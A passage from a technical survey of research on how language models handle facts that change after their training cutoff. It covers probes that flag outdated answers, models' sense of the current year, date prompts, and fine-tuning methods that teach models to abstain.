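Models sometimes name a former holder of a role even when the role hasn't changed hands since the cutoff. The probe gave those answers negative scores on average, but gave positive scores to answers naming a former holder when the fact had changed, which suggests that it also isn't just reacting to old names.

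The most important rival explanation is that the probe has only learned how often each fact changes. Elbadry and colleagues tested this with the constant-rate formula, which uses nothing from the model:

| AUROC | Facts that had changed before the cutoff (92% of questions) | Facts with no earlier change (8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-rate formula | 0.709 | 0.500 |
| Probe | 0.905 | 0.777 |

The probe did better in both groups, so it must use something besides the number of past changes. It worked best on facts whose holders often appear near dates in the Dolma collection (0.945 for the top quarter and 0.782 for the bottom quarter). Dolma isn't these models' training data, but the pattern suggests that the probe relies on what a model learned in training about when things happened.

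The probe's direction was almost at right angles to the directions of probes for correctness and uncertainty, with cosines no higher than 0.09. This is weak evidence, because any two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. In a stronger test, removing the correctness and uncertainty directions from the hidden states and retraining the probe changed its AUROC by at most 0.002. Removing ten directions for either property changed it by at most 0.006. The probe therefore doesn't depend on those directions, but correctness could hardly have helped it, since the models were wrong about most facts of both kinds.

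### What the probe may have learned

The probe seems at first to contradict the two-worlds argument that nothing inside a model can reveal whether Lind resigned after the cutoff. The paper doesn't discuss this argument, but one can apply it to the experiment.

Suppose Lind is in the test set and everything else is the same in both worlds. The models and training labels are identical, so the two probes are too, and they give Lind the same score. That score is misleading in one of the worlds. A high score can therefore only mean that facts with hidden states like hers had often changed by the time the researchers looked them up.

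A high AUROC is compatible with this if many changes are predictable. Text from before the cutoff can show when a term ends, how long someone has been in charge, or that a coach's team keeps losing. The hidden states evidently carry some information of this kind. Fierro and colleagues trained probes to distinguish changeable relations from permanent relations that can also have several answers. On relations not used in training, the probes were 74 to 88% accurate, while a classifier using only the wording of the statements reached 60%. All four of Elbadry and colleagues' main relations are changeable, so their probe must make finer distinctions, such as between an office that will keep its holder and one that is about to change hands.

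The labels also give the probe information, because they come from Wikidata records made after the cutoff. Pennsylvania was one of several US states that got a new governor in January 2023. A probe trained on some of those states could learn to give the others high scores. Keeping each fact on one side of the split doesn't prevent this, since the states changed governors at the same time. The probe would then combine what the model knows about elections with news it never had.

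Elbadry and colleagues argue from a further experiment that the signal depends on the particular model. They took facts that changed after model A's cutoff but before model B's, asked both models the same questions, and scored each model with its own probe. A scored higher in 97.5 to 99.8% of cases, even when the cutoffs were only three months apart. They reason that the questions can't explain the difference because both models got the same ones.

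However, each probe had learned from labels based on its own model's cutoff, and that difference alone could produce the result. Suppose the hidden states of both models encode only that a governor's term is expected to end around March 2023. A's probe learns to give positive scores to terms that end after September 2022, A's cutoff. B's probe learns to do the same for terms that end after December 2023, B's cutoff. The expected end date is six months after A's cutoff but nine months before B's, so A gets the higher score even though both models contain the same information.

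Another possible explanation is that B's training data may name the new governor, which would give B evidence that no further change is coming soon. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of the labels. Training a probe on A's hidden states with B's labels could separate them, but the paper reports no such test. If A's scores fell to B's level, the labels' dividing line would explain the difference.

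The probes may even have been trained on the answers to some of these questions. One pair of models shared 985 matched questions, but the test set, a fifth of the whole dataset, has only about 700. Many of the 985 must have come from the training set, unless the researchers scored them with separate probes, which the paper doesn't mention for this experiment.

The results suggest that hidden states help predict which facts are likely to have changed, and do so better than the number of past changes. They don't show that a model can detect when its own answer is outdated. No independent replication seems to exist yet, and the paper leaves larger models and later time periods to future work. Later time periods matter most in practice, because a probe fitted to changes up to April 2026 may have the wrong decision boundary by 2028.

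### Choosing which answers to check

A prediction that a fact has probably changed can still be useful, because it can decide when to look something up. Zhang and Choi already tried this with their duration model, which never reads the answering model's hidden states. Elbadry and colleagues simulated it by ranking the test questions in several ways and checking the top 20% against Wikidata:

| How they ranked the questions | Share of outdated facts found |
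|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Probe for correctness | 29% |
| Entropy of the answer's first word | 45% |
| Constant-rate formula | 49% |
| Probe for changed facts | 63% |

A system using first-word entropy had to check 29% of the questions to match the accuracy that the probe gave with 20% checked. Entropy does better here than its near-chance AUROC would suggest, which fits the earlier point that it helps somewhat to find outdated answers.

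Every lookup in the simulation returns the correct answer, so accuracy would probably be lower in practice. The simulation's accuracy figures also imply that the models were right about 65% of the time without any lookups. But in the dataset counts, even the best model answered only 24% of the questions about unchanged facts correctly, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

In a second simulation, which counted only answers naming a real past or present holder, the probe detected 66% of the outdated answers on average, compared with 34% for the best of nine rival methods. The gap varied a lot between models, with 84% against 38% for Qwen 2.5 but only 54% against 46% for Llama 3.1.

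The constant-rate formula may be more practical for a commercial model whose hidden states are secret. It found almost half of the outdated facts in the first simulation without using the model, but it needs a record of past changes.

### A readable signal may go unused

A probe can show that hidden states contain a useful warning, but not that the model uses it to answer more cautiously. The model's later layers combine the same numbers using their own weights, which may ignore the pattern the probe relies on. For example, the hidden state for a question about a coach probably indicates that the subject is a football club. The model may use this to pick a plausible name. A probe trained on later records can use the same information to predict that the coach has left by now, a prediction the model did not need to make.

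Elbadry and colleagues used steering to test whether models use their internal signals of outdated facts. For questions about heads of government, they took the average hidden state for answers naming someone who left office before the training cutoff and subtracted the average for correct answers. Removing the resulting direction from the hidden states changed none of 300 answers in Llama 2 and at most 9% in three other models, so the models barely depend on it.

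Adding the direction lowered the outdated name's score, or logit, in all five models tested. In Llama 2, that logit fell by 3.5, while the current holder's rose by only 0.03. In Gemma 2 9B, the current holder's rose by 4.0, perhaps because the training data already mentioned many of these people in other roles. Adding the direction also tended to push models away from correct answers and confabulations. The researchers infer that the direction reflects competition between candidate names and isn't specific to outdated facts.

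They conclude that the models store the outcome of this competition but don't use it to produce the answer. That may be right, but the steering direction was nearly orthogonal to the probe's direction (average cosine 0.06), so the experiment leaves open whether the models use the signal that the probe reads. A more informative test, similar to Che and Li's, would copy the natural value along the probe's direction from a question about a changed fact into one about an unchanged fact, and check whether the model becomes more hesitant.

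### Older and newer facts in the same model

Some outdated answers occur even though the model has learned the newer fact, because it is still more likely to output the older one. This can happen when the fact changed before the training cutoff.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for such cases among 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024, again from Wikidata. They tested four models trained only to predict the next word, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each handover, they compared the probabilities of the old and new names after a plain question ("Who is the ...?") and a dated one ("As of 2024, who was the ...?"). They kept only handovers where the new name had an average probability of at least about 5% per token after the dated question, as a sign that the model had learned it. This left 28 to 66% of the handovers, depending on the model.

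In 4 to 10% of the remaining cases, the model ranked the old name higher after the plain question and the new name higher after the dated one. In the three larger models, these conflicts were most common for handovers in 2020 and 2021. The handovers that caused conflicts mostly differed between models, and only six caused one in all four.

Putting a short date phrase before the plain question got the model to give the new name in 61 to 81% of the conflicts, while telling it to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact worked in only 15 to 42%. The first figure is expected to be high because the researchers had selected these cases on the basis that a dated question worked.

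Hossain and colleagues used activation patching to find where the date takes effect. They ran the model on the dated question and saved one layer's hidden state at the last word of the prompt. They then ran the model on the plain question, replacing the hidden state in the same place with the saved one. If the new name became more probable than the old one, the saved state carried enough information to change the answer.

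Patching the hidden state at the last word flipped 72 to 85% of the answers at each model's best layer. Neighbouring layers worked almost as well, and all were in the upper part of the network. The exact layer shouldn't be given much weight, because the hidden state at the last word largely determines the next word, so replacing it near the final layer is close to replacing the answer itself. Patching does confirm that the model can produce the new name from its own weights.

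A more targeted edit was less effective. Hossain and colleagues averaged the change in hidden state that a date causes and added this average to the hidden state for the plain question. This edit flipped 29 to 62% of the conflicts, compared with 18 to 31% for a random direction of the same strength. The difference was large for the two Qwen models but small for Mistral (29% versus 24%) and Llama 3.1 (38% versus 31%). All these results come from comparing the probabilities of two given names. When the models wrote freely, no method made them produce the new name consistently.

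*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) also uses patching to locate conflicting facts from training data. Hossain and colleagues say that it uses invented biographies, while their own test uses real handovers.

A probe could not reliably find these conflicts. Its AUROC was 0.47 to 0.66 on people and organisations it hadn't trained on. An earlier version of the test had given 0.60 to 0.69, but it allowed records about the same subject to appear in both the training and test sets.

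A probe can predict changes after the cutoff better than it can predict a conflict within the model's own weights, probably because changes in the world follow terms of office and typical tenures, which a probe can learn from other examples. Whether a model gives the old name or the new one depends on details of its training data that may differ for every fact. The two papers also used different models and read the hidden state at different points, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

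The two failures need different remedies. If Lind resigned a year before the cutoff and the model learned her successor's name, the weights contain both names. Adding a date to the question, patching a hidden state or improving training can then make the model choose the right name without new information about the company.

Patching copies a hidden state from a run in which the model gives the right answer. If Lind resigned after the training cutoff, no date in the prompt can produce such a run, except by a lucky guess. Her successor's name might appear in the training data, perhaps as her deputy, but the data doesn't record the appointment. An edit that replaced Lind with her deputy would make the same change whether or not she had resigned, so it would be wrong if she still runs the company.

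## What year a model takes it to be

Knowing today's date could make a model less confident that Mara Lind still runs the company, although the model can't tell from the date whether she has resigned since its training cutoff. The date can have this effect only if the model takes today to be later than that cutoff.

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used two measures of what year models take it to be. The measures often agree, but changing one usually doesn't change the other.

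### The year implied by verb tense

One measure uses grammar. The researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and recorded the probabilities of the next word. If "was" is likely, the model treats 1960 as past. They repeated this for other years, adding up the probabilities of the past forms ("was" and "were") and of the present and future forms ("is", "are" and "will"). The tense year is the first year for which the past forms are less likely:

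$$y_{\text{tense}} = \min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{present or future})\,\}$$

If the past forms get 60% and the other forms get 35% for 2022, and the past forms get 40% and the other forms get 55% for 2023, the tense year is 2023.

In 13 base models, the tense year differed from the end of the training data by about 10 months on average. It was correct for four models, one or two years too early for eight, and a year too late for one. Estimates from perplexity were off by 2.7 years.

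Models appear to learn the tense year from how people write about each year. OLMo 2, a family of open models with public training data, learned to predict text in two stages, each with a different mix of documents. The smaller model's tense year was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second. Counting which verbs follow "In [year] there" in samples of the documents gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second.

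### The year a model states

The other measure is how a model answers ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?" Before post-training, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. The first step of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. After that step, the model always answered 2023, the year its training data ended.

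To find the source of this answer, van Adrichem and colleagues altered the example conversations. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still gave a consistent answer, but it was 2021. When they added a constant to every year in the examples, the model's answer moved by almost exactly that amount. For example, a model fine-tuned on conversations set 200 years later gave the year as 2223. So fine-tuning teaches the model to give a consistent answer, and the years in the examples largely determine what that answer is.

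Training therefore fixes the year a model states. In 2026, the OLMo 2 model will presumably still answer 2023 unless the prompt contains a date. Some models keep giving such a year even when corrected, as when one denied Andrej Karpathy's statement that it was 2025.

### Changing one year but not the other

The easiest way to update a model is to put the year in its system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with every year from 1900 to 2250, using a small OLMo 2 model they had fine-tuned with such prompts. The stated year matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases, and the tense year matched it in 1.7%. Without the fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

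They also fine-tuned models on the altered conversations and tried weight editing, which changes a small part of a model's weights directly. This table gives the stated year, followed by the tense year, for three of the target years:

| | Target 2008 | Target 2029 | Target 2058 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt | 2008, 2020 | 2029, 2029 | 2058, 2030 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 2008, 2020 | 2030, 2029 | 2058, 2050 |
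| Weight edit for the stated year | 2008, 2022 | 2029, 2022 | 2058, 2022 |
| Weight edit for the tense year | 2023, 2005 | 2023, 2029 | 2023, 2060 |

The weight edits are the clearest evidence that the two years depend on different mechanisms, because each edit changed the year it targeted and left the other almost unchanged.

Experiments on the hidden states of a larger OLMo 2 model support the same conclusion. The tense depends on a single direction in the hidden state at the year's last token. Replacing the value along that direction with one from another year changes the verb to match. The experiments did not reveal a similarly consistent location for the stated year. The parts of the model that mattered differed between "What is the current year?" and "What is the date today?", and the most influential position was often the first word of the prompt, even if that word had nothing to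 do with time.

The 1.7% figure probably understates how well prompting would work in ordinary use. Most of the 351 target years were decades or centuries from the cutoff, and only an exact match counted. The tense year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, and it matched the 2029 target exactly. A chatbot usually needs to shift its year by only one to three years, and the paper gives no separate figure for shifts that small.

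Models also differ in how often their tense year matches. Qwen 3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters all stated the right year for all 351 targets, but their tense year matched in only about 1% of cases for the 4- and 9-billion versions and 53% for the 27-billion version. The match rate didn't rise consistently with size, because the 2-billion version reached 36%.

### Facts older than either year

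A model's facts can be older than both its stated year and its tense year. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo 2 models for the most recent instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host of the Winter Olympics. PyeongChang would have been the right answer from 2018 until early 2022.

Before post-training, the models gave the answer that was correct in 2023 only 4% of the time. They gave a real but older answer 81% of the time and invented one the other 15%. After fine-tuning, they declined 54% of the questions, gave the correct 2023 answer to 25% and invented an answer to 5%, which leaves about 16% with older answers. These are small models, and larger ones may do better.

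Models also tend to give dates for their own cutoffs that are too early. Pęzik and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024, while Anthropic's date was January 2025, and that Claude 3 Opus gave 2021, while Anthropic's was August 2023. A model that made this mistake but used the correct date for today would overestimate how much time had passed since its cutoff, and so be too cautious. Overconfidence requires a different mistake, such as assuming that today's date is the cutoff date or ignoring the gap between them.

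### How a date selects a fact

A date in a question can change what a model recalls. The correct completion of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid, but if the year is changed to 2020, it is Juventus. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, traced how information about the year reaches the answer in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

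Attention lets the hidden state at each word draw on earlier words. The researchers selectively blocked these connections and found two main routes by which the year affects the answer. In the early to middle layers, the year changes the hidden state at Ronaldo's name to favour his club in that year. From the middle layers onwards, the hidden state at the last word of the prompt also draws on the year directly, and the upper layers turn this into a preference for one club.

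To see how the routes combine, Niwa and colleagues measured the logit of the correct answer minus that of an answer from another year. They then calculated the gain, *G*, from opening each route, compared with blocking all access to the year. The gains roughly add up:

$$G_{\text{name}} + G_{\text{last word}} \approx G_{\text{both}}$$

The two sides differed by less than 5% in three models and by 7% in the fourth. In 73 to 82% of the cases where at least one route helped, both did. The route through the name contributed more for people's offices, and the direct route contributed more for sports teams.

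The experiment used only years from 2010 to 2020 and questions that the models answered correctly, so the year selected among names that a model had already learned. A model with a 2023 cutoff has no name linked to 2025. If someone asks it who runs a company in 2025, the same process might favour the latest name it has, Lind. Selecting a name is also different from being confident in it, and the study didn't measure confidence.

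The position of the date may matter too. The hidden state at each word depends only on that word and the words before it, so the year can influence the answer through the name only if it comes before the name. In "Who runs the company as of 2025?", the year comes too late to affect the hidden state at "company". Niwa and colleagues didn't test that order.

### Telling a model to ignore later events

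To test forecasting on past events, researchers have tried telling models to ignore everything after an earlier date. This is the reverse of the problem with Lind, because the model must leave out facts it has instead of allowing for facts it lacks, but it shows how much a date in the prompt controls a model's answers.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, found that three models prompted to pretend they had an earlier cutoff did so in about 82.5% of direct questions, such as who was US president, but in only 19.2% of questions about the consequences of later events. For example, a model pretending its cutoff is 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020. Answering 2021 requires knowledge of the pandemic, which the question doesn't mention. Models trained to reason did better on questions about consequences. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 70 to 72% and o3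 in 48 to 53%, compared with 13 to 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o.

Asking an ordinary model to reason can have the opposite effect. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested several prompts on the questions about consequences:

| Correct under the earlier cutoff | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction | 39.0% | 50.5% |
| Plus "Let's think step by step" | 32.6% | 25.1% |
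| Plus restating the cutoff before answering | 53.2% | 64.6% |

Asai and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning brings up events from after the cutoff. Their baseline isn't comparable with the earlier study's, partly because they kept only questions that every model had answered correctly without a cutoff.

They also asked whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, using cutoffs up to nine years before the event. With the basic instruction, Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered "No" 72% of the time. This rose to 89.5% when the model restated its cutoff and then recalled a relevant fact before answering. But "No" was the right answer for every cutoff, so a model that always answered "No" would have scored 100%.

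The wording of a date instruction also affects how well it works. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that models used more later facts when told "Assume today is May 1, 2009" than when told "Use only information available before May 1, 2009". The instruction also worked better before the question than after it. The researchers conclude that models respond to the phrasing without checking each fact against the date. They then trained two Qwen models to make that check, which reduced the use of later facts by about 42 and 38 percentage points.

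A chatbot's system prompt often includes today's date but no instructions on what to infer from it. If Ding and colleagues are right, an explicit rule such as "treat answers about current officeholders as possibly outdated" should work better, but they didn't test such rules.

### Does confidence change with the date?

Models can have today's date in the prompt and still answer as if it were earlier. *ViAdminShift* put the date in the system prompt and asked about 80 old Vietnamese addresses. With reasoning turned off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province 68 to 100% of the time, even though they had learned about the reform. Putting the same date in the question worked better for most models. With reasoning on, an "as of" date in the question eliminated these outdated answers in seven of eight models.

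These models already had a newer answer available, so the result may not apply to changes after the cutoff. *ViAdminShift* also cites a 2026 study in which Wallat and colleagues put both today's date and the cutoff before the question. The gains were mostly small.

Llama models sometimes compare their training cutoff with the current date they are given, but not in a useful way. *The Date You Didn't Set* searched for dates that would most disrupt a model's answers. With one date in the year 3846, Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.5 percentage points lower on multiple-choice questions unrelated to the date. The Llama models lost points mostly by refusing to answer, sometimes mentioning that their cutoff was December 2023 and the current year was 3846.

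The model doesn't seem to have worked out the elapsed time, since any date in 3846 should then have had much the same effect. When the researchers fixed the day at July 14, no year from 1 to 9999 lowered the model's score on those questions by more than 5.2 points. Dates from 2024 to 2026 caused no significant loss of accuracy in any of the six models tested. The answers to these timeless questions don't depend on the date, so the result doesn't show how the models would treat facts that go out of date.

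In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) did measure calibration while changing the date. They tested nine models with dates throughout 2024, again on questions whose answers don't depend on time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU had a standard deviation across dates of about 2.6% of its average. Accuracy showed no consistent trend over the year. The date therefore acted as noise, but the study included no facts for which a later date should have lowered confidence.

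The best evidence on whether models use elapsed time comes from AI agents. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) wrote conversations in which an agent looks something up and the user later asks about it again. The subjects ranged from stock prices to published regulations, and the delay varied in length. At least five people judged whether the agent should answer directly or check again.

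The researchers averaged each model's scores on cases where people wanted a check and cases where they didn't, so guessing gives 50%. Without timestamps, models did about as well as guessing. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Instructions in the prompt helped most models only a little, while training for this task helped more. The judgement is similar to the one needed for Lind, although the old information was in the conversation rather than in the model's weights. The agent must combine how quickly a fact changes, *r*, with how much time has passed, *t*.

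No published study seems to have told a model both today's date and its training cutoff, then measured its confidence in facts that may have changed in between. Kirichenko and colleagues came closest when they tested a longer prompt that stated the cutoff but also gave other instructions. The tense results make it plausible that a model would repeat the date and remain just as confident in Lind, but they are about verbs, not confidence in facts.

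A direct test would be to give a model the same questions with and without the two dates. With the dates, confidence should fall most for facts that change often and not at all for birthplaces. If it didn't fall for any facts, the model would not be using the dates. If it fell equally for all facts, the dates would only have made the model less confident overall.

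## Training models to say they do not know

A date in the prompt helps only if the model has learned what to conclude from it. Post-training could teach this, since it already teaches models when to decline a question. But the usual way of teaching a model to decline relies on a set of known correct answers, which can't include changes that happen after training.

### Sorting questions by what the model knows

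Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) describe an early version of the usual method in *R-Tuning*. Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model the correct answer to every question, whether or not the model knew it, which they argue teaches the model to guess. They instead asked the model each training question first and checked its answer. They then built a training text from the question, the correct answer and the line "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", ending with "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not.

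After fine-tuning on such texts, three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters declined 87 to 99% of questions that have no answer, such as questions about made-up concepts. Models with ordinary fine-tuning declined 1 to 35%, even though the prompt allowed them to decline. The test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

Zhang and colleagues ranked each model's answers to answerable questions by confidence, then used a score called average precision to measure how well the ranking put correct answers above wrong ones. On kinds of facts outside the training set, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 77.3, compared with 64.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6, slightly below the 78.1 it reached with ordinary fine-tuning. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't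 isolate how well the model judges which of its answers to doubt.

Researchers still use this way of sorting questions. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses R-Tuning in its experiments because many others had adopted it. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) likewise defines a known question as one that the model answers correctly before fine-tuning. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes other versions that add a special "rejection" token to the model's vocabulary, and notes that such training can leave a model too cautious or too ready to make things up.

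### What an answer key can label

An outdated answer gets the right label only if the answer key was written after the fact changed. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the Llama model whose data ends in December 2023, using a key from June 2024, and the model names Mara Lind as the head of her company. If she resigned in March 2024, her name doesn't match the key, so the training text ends with "I am unsure". If she resigned in 2025 instead, the key still lists her, and the text ends with "I am sure".

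The model would still learn something general from the newer key. At a rate of one change every five years, about 10% of offices like Lind's change hands within six months. The model can't tell which ones, so the best it can learn is to be about 90% sure of its answers for the whole group (ignoring answers that were wrong from the start). That confidence is right in June 2024, but by the middle of 2025, 26% of the offices have changed hands and the model is still 90% sure.

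A developer could fix part of this by labelling the same questions against answer keys from several dates and putting the matching date in each prompt. The model could then learn how quickly each kind of answer goes out of date, although it would have to extrapolate to dates after the newest key. None of the training experiments described here does this.

Zhang and colleagues also tried sorting the questions without an answer key. They asked the model each question ten times and labelled the half with the most varied answers "unsure". This often worked slightly better than the original method. It would work worse for changed facts, because it would label a consistent but outdated answer "sure" even if the developer already had the correct answer.

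### How learning new facts erodes abstention

A developer could fine-tune the model on the new answers instead of teaching it to doubt the old ones, but this can damage other things the model has learned.

Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that models fine-tuned on unfamiliar facts start to make mistakes on questions they used to answer correctly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 questions it reliably answered correctly and 8,000 it never answered correctly. They set aside other questions it reliably answered correctly to test whether it would forget the answers.

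During the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format and answered 93% of the held-out questions correctly. Its accuracy then fell to 78% as it learned the unfamiliar facts. When the researchers left those facts out of the data, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

The new facts seem to interfere with similar old ones. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting.

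Those questions all have answers that the model knew, so the experiment can't show whether the model became less willing to abstain. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, measured that directly. They took two chat models that abstained on unfamiliar questions and fine-tuned them on new facts until they knew nearly all of them. Two of the training sets, PISTOL and TOFU, contain invented facts. The third contains real news from January to June 2025, after both models' cutoffs. The researchers then asked unrelated questions about invented things. People judged how often Llama 3 8B admitted that it didn't know:

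| Training method | After PISTOL | After TOFU | After 2025 news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 0.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Experience replay | 81% | 49% | 65% |
| SEAT | 95% | 98% | 98% |

Ordinary fine-tuning eliminated abstention. R-Tuning hardly helped, though here it had to preserve abstention while the model memorised new facts, a task it was not originally tested on. Experience replay, which mixes other unseen data into the training, preserved some abstention.

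One likely cause of overconfidence is that every training example ends with an answer, so the model learns always to give one. Shen and colleagues emphasise a change in the model's hidden states, which formed separate groups for well-known and invented facts before fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning on PISTOL, the hidden states for the invented TOFU facts, which the model had never seen, were no longer distinguishable from those for the facts it had learned.

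They also derive a limit on how much abstention can change:

$$|A_{\mathrm{new}} - A_{\mathrm{old}}| \le C \cdot \mathrm{average}\,\lVert h_{\mathrm{new}}(q) - h_{\mathrm{old}}(q)\rVert$$

Here *A* is the model's average tendency to abstain on questions *q* that it should decline, *h* is the final hidden state, and *C* is a constant. Abstention therefore can't collapse unless the hidden states for those questions change a lot, though they could change a lot without affecting abstention.

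SEAT limits this movement in two ways. It freezes a random 80% or so of the model's weights. It also makes a copy of each training example with an invented name in place of the real one, and penalises the model for answering the copy differently from the original model:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{facts}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\mathrm{old}} \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{new}}\right)$$

The first term rewards learning the new facts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's word probabilities on the altered copies differ from the old model's, and γ sets the weight of this penalty. For example, if the model learns how much text Claude Fable 5.1 can take in, the penalty discourages it from also giving a figure for the nonexistent Claude Ballad 6.

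After Llama was trained on PISTOL, freezing weights and applying the penalty together preserved 95% abstention, compared with 81% for freezing weights alone and 63% for the penalty alone. Kaplan and colleagues used a similar penalty, with a copy of the model from early in fine-tuning as the reference. This reduced the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2.

Shen and colleagues give one example of a real question about an event after the training cutoff: "Whose death did Kevin Farrell announce on April 21, 2025?" The answer is Pope Francis. The original Llama model and the SEAT version both answered that they had no information about this. After ordinary fine-tuning, the Llama model answered that a 14-year-old boy had died.

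Unlike that question, "Who is the pope?" includes no recent date and describes no new event, and the original model would presumably answer "Francis". SEAT is meant to preserve the original model's behaviour on everything outside the new facts, so it would tend to preserve outdated answers as well as appropriate refusals.

### Separate refusals for unknown and later events

In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained models to give different reasons for declining to answer. They used language models to invent 41 events for 2030 to 2035, including a World Cup, typhoons and a British general election, and checked them by hand for contradictions. Because the events are fictional, no model could have learned about them earlier.

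Their method, Synapse, first trains a model on generated news articles about the events. It then uses direct preference optimization, a form of post-training that makes one of two responses to a question more likely and the other less likely. For a question about an inserted event, the preferred response gives the new answer, and the rejected response may be an outdated answer, a made-up answer or an unnecessary refusal.

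In 40% of the event-related pairs, the preferred response is an abstention. The model learns to reply that it has no record of other invented events from 2030 to 2035, and that events from 2036 onwards are after its knowledge cutoff of December 2035. It also learns to decline overly detailed questions, such as what the temperature was on the day of a hurricane.

The reply "I have no record of that event" avoids premise denial and would also suit questions about the last months before a real cutoff. To get a model to give both replies correctly, a developer would need to teach it when its cutoff is, as Synapse does.

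Zheng and colleagues tested abstention on 258 questions about unknown events and details that were not in the training data. These are the results after inserting 542 facts:

| Abstained | Original model | Synapse, event data only | Synapse with general data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 72.5% | 74.8% |

Half of the full training mixture is general data, which consists of preference pairs on ordinary requests. With this data included, Llama abstained on six more questions than the original model, Gemma on 21 more and OLMo on 29 fewer. The training mostly kept abstention near its old level while the models learned new facts, and didn't reliably raise it. Even keeping it there took deliberate effort, since in a smaller experiment with 150 facts, Llama abstained only 1.4% of the time after training on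 the articles alone.

The original models already did fairly well, possibly because many of the questions include late dates that show they are about events after the cutoff. The scores also combine all the kinds of question, so they don't show whether the models learned when to cite the cutoff and when to reply that they had no record.

The test shows some transfer to new events of familiar kinds, but it doesn't include real events after the models' real cutoffs. Neither refusal covers Lind's case, because the model has a record of who runs her company and the question contains no date after the cutoff. Synapse trains models to reject outdated answers, but only for facts whose replacements it also teaches.

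### Confidence in edited facts

Knowledge editing replaces an outdated answer without retraining the whole model, so it takes less compute. It can also change how confident the model is.

Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, tested three editing methods on ten models. Most of their edits inserted false facts, such as that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, and they counted the inserted answer as correct. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the answer's words.

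One method, ROME, finds weights that contribute strongly to the old answer and changes them. On reworded questions, the edited Llama 3 8B chat model was underconfident, giving the new answer 64% of the time with an average confidence of 56%. Before the edit, it had been slightly overconfident, giving the old answer 21% of the time with 24% confidence.

Most successful edits had this effect, but failed edits could do the opposite. After being edited with a method called MEND, the Llama 2 chat model answered only 14% of the reworded questions correctly, with 35% confidence.

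Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that an edit counts as successful once the new answer is more likely than any other, so nothing pushes its probability up to match the model's accuracy. In models post-trained on human feedback, the underconfidence from editing sometimes cancelled out the usual overconfidence. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in a later journal paper, *The Effect of Knowledge Editing Methods on Confidence Calibration*.

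The experiment measured confidence only in the edited facts, so it doesn't show that editing cures overconfidence about changed facts. If a developer inserted the name of Lind's successor, the model might be too unsure of that name, but the result gives no reason to expect it to be less confident about who holds other offices that had changed hands.

### Rewards for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly, instead of giving the model example refusals to imitate. RLCR rewards a model for stating an accurate confidence. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to reply "No Answer" to unanswerable questions about particular periods. One such question concerns the actress Anna Karina, who divorced in 1965 and had no spouse from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre as her spouse for that period.

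A correct "No Answer" earned 1 point. A fully correct answer earned 2 points, because the reward added scores for overlapping words and for an exact match. Inventing an answer to an unanswerable question earned nothing, as did responding "No Answer" to an answerable one.

This scoring still encourages some guessing, because a model can score higher by answering even when "No Answer" is more likely to be right. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering correctly and there is a 60% chance that the question has no answer. Answering earns 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points on average, while "No Answer" earns 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

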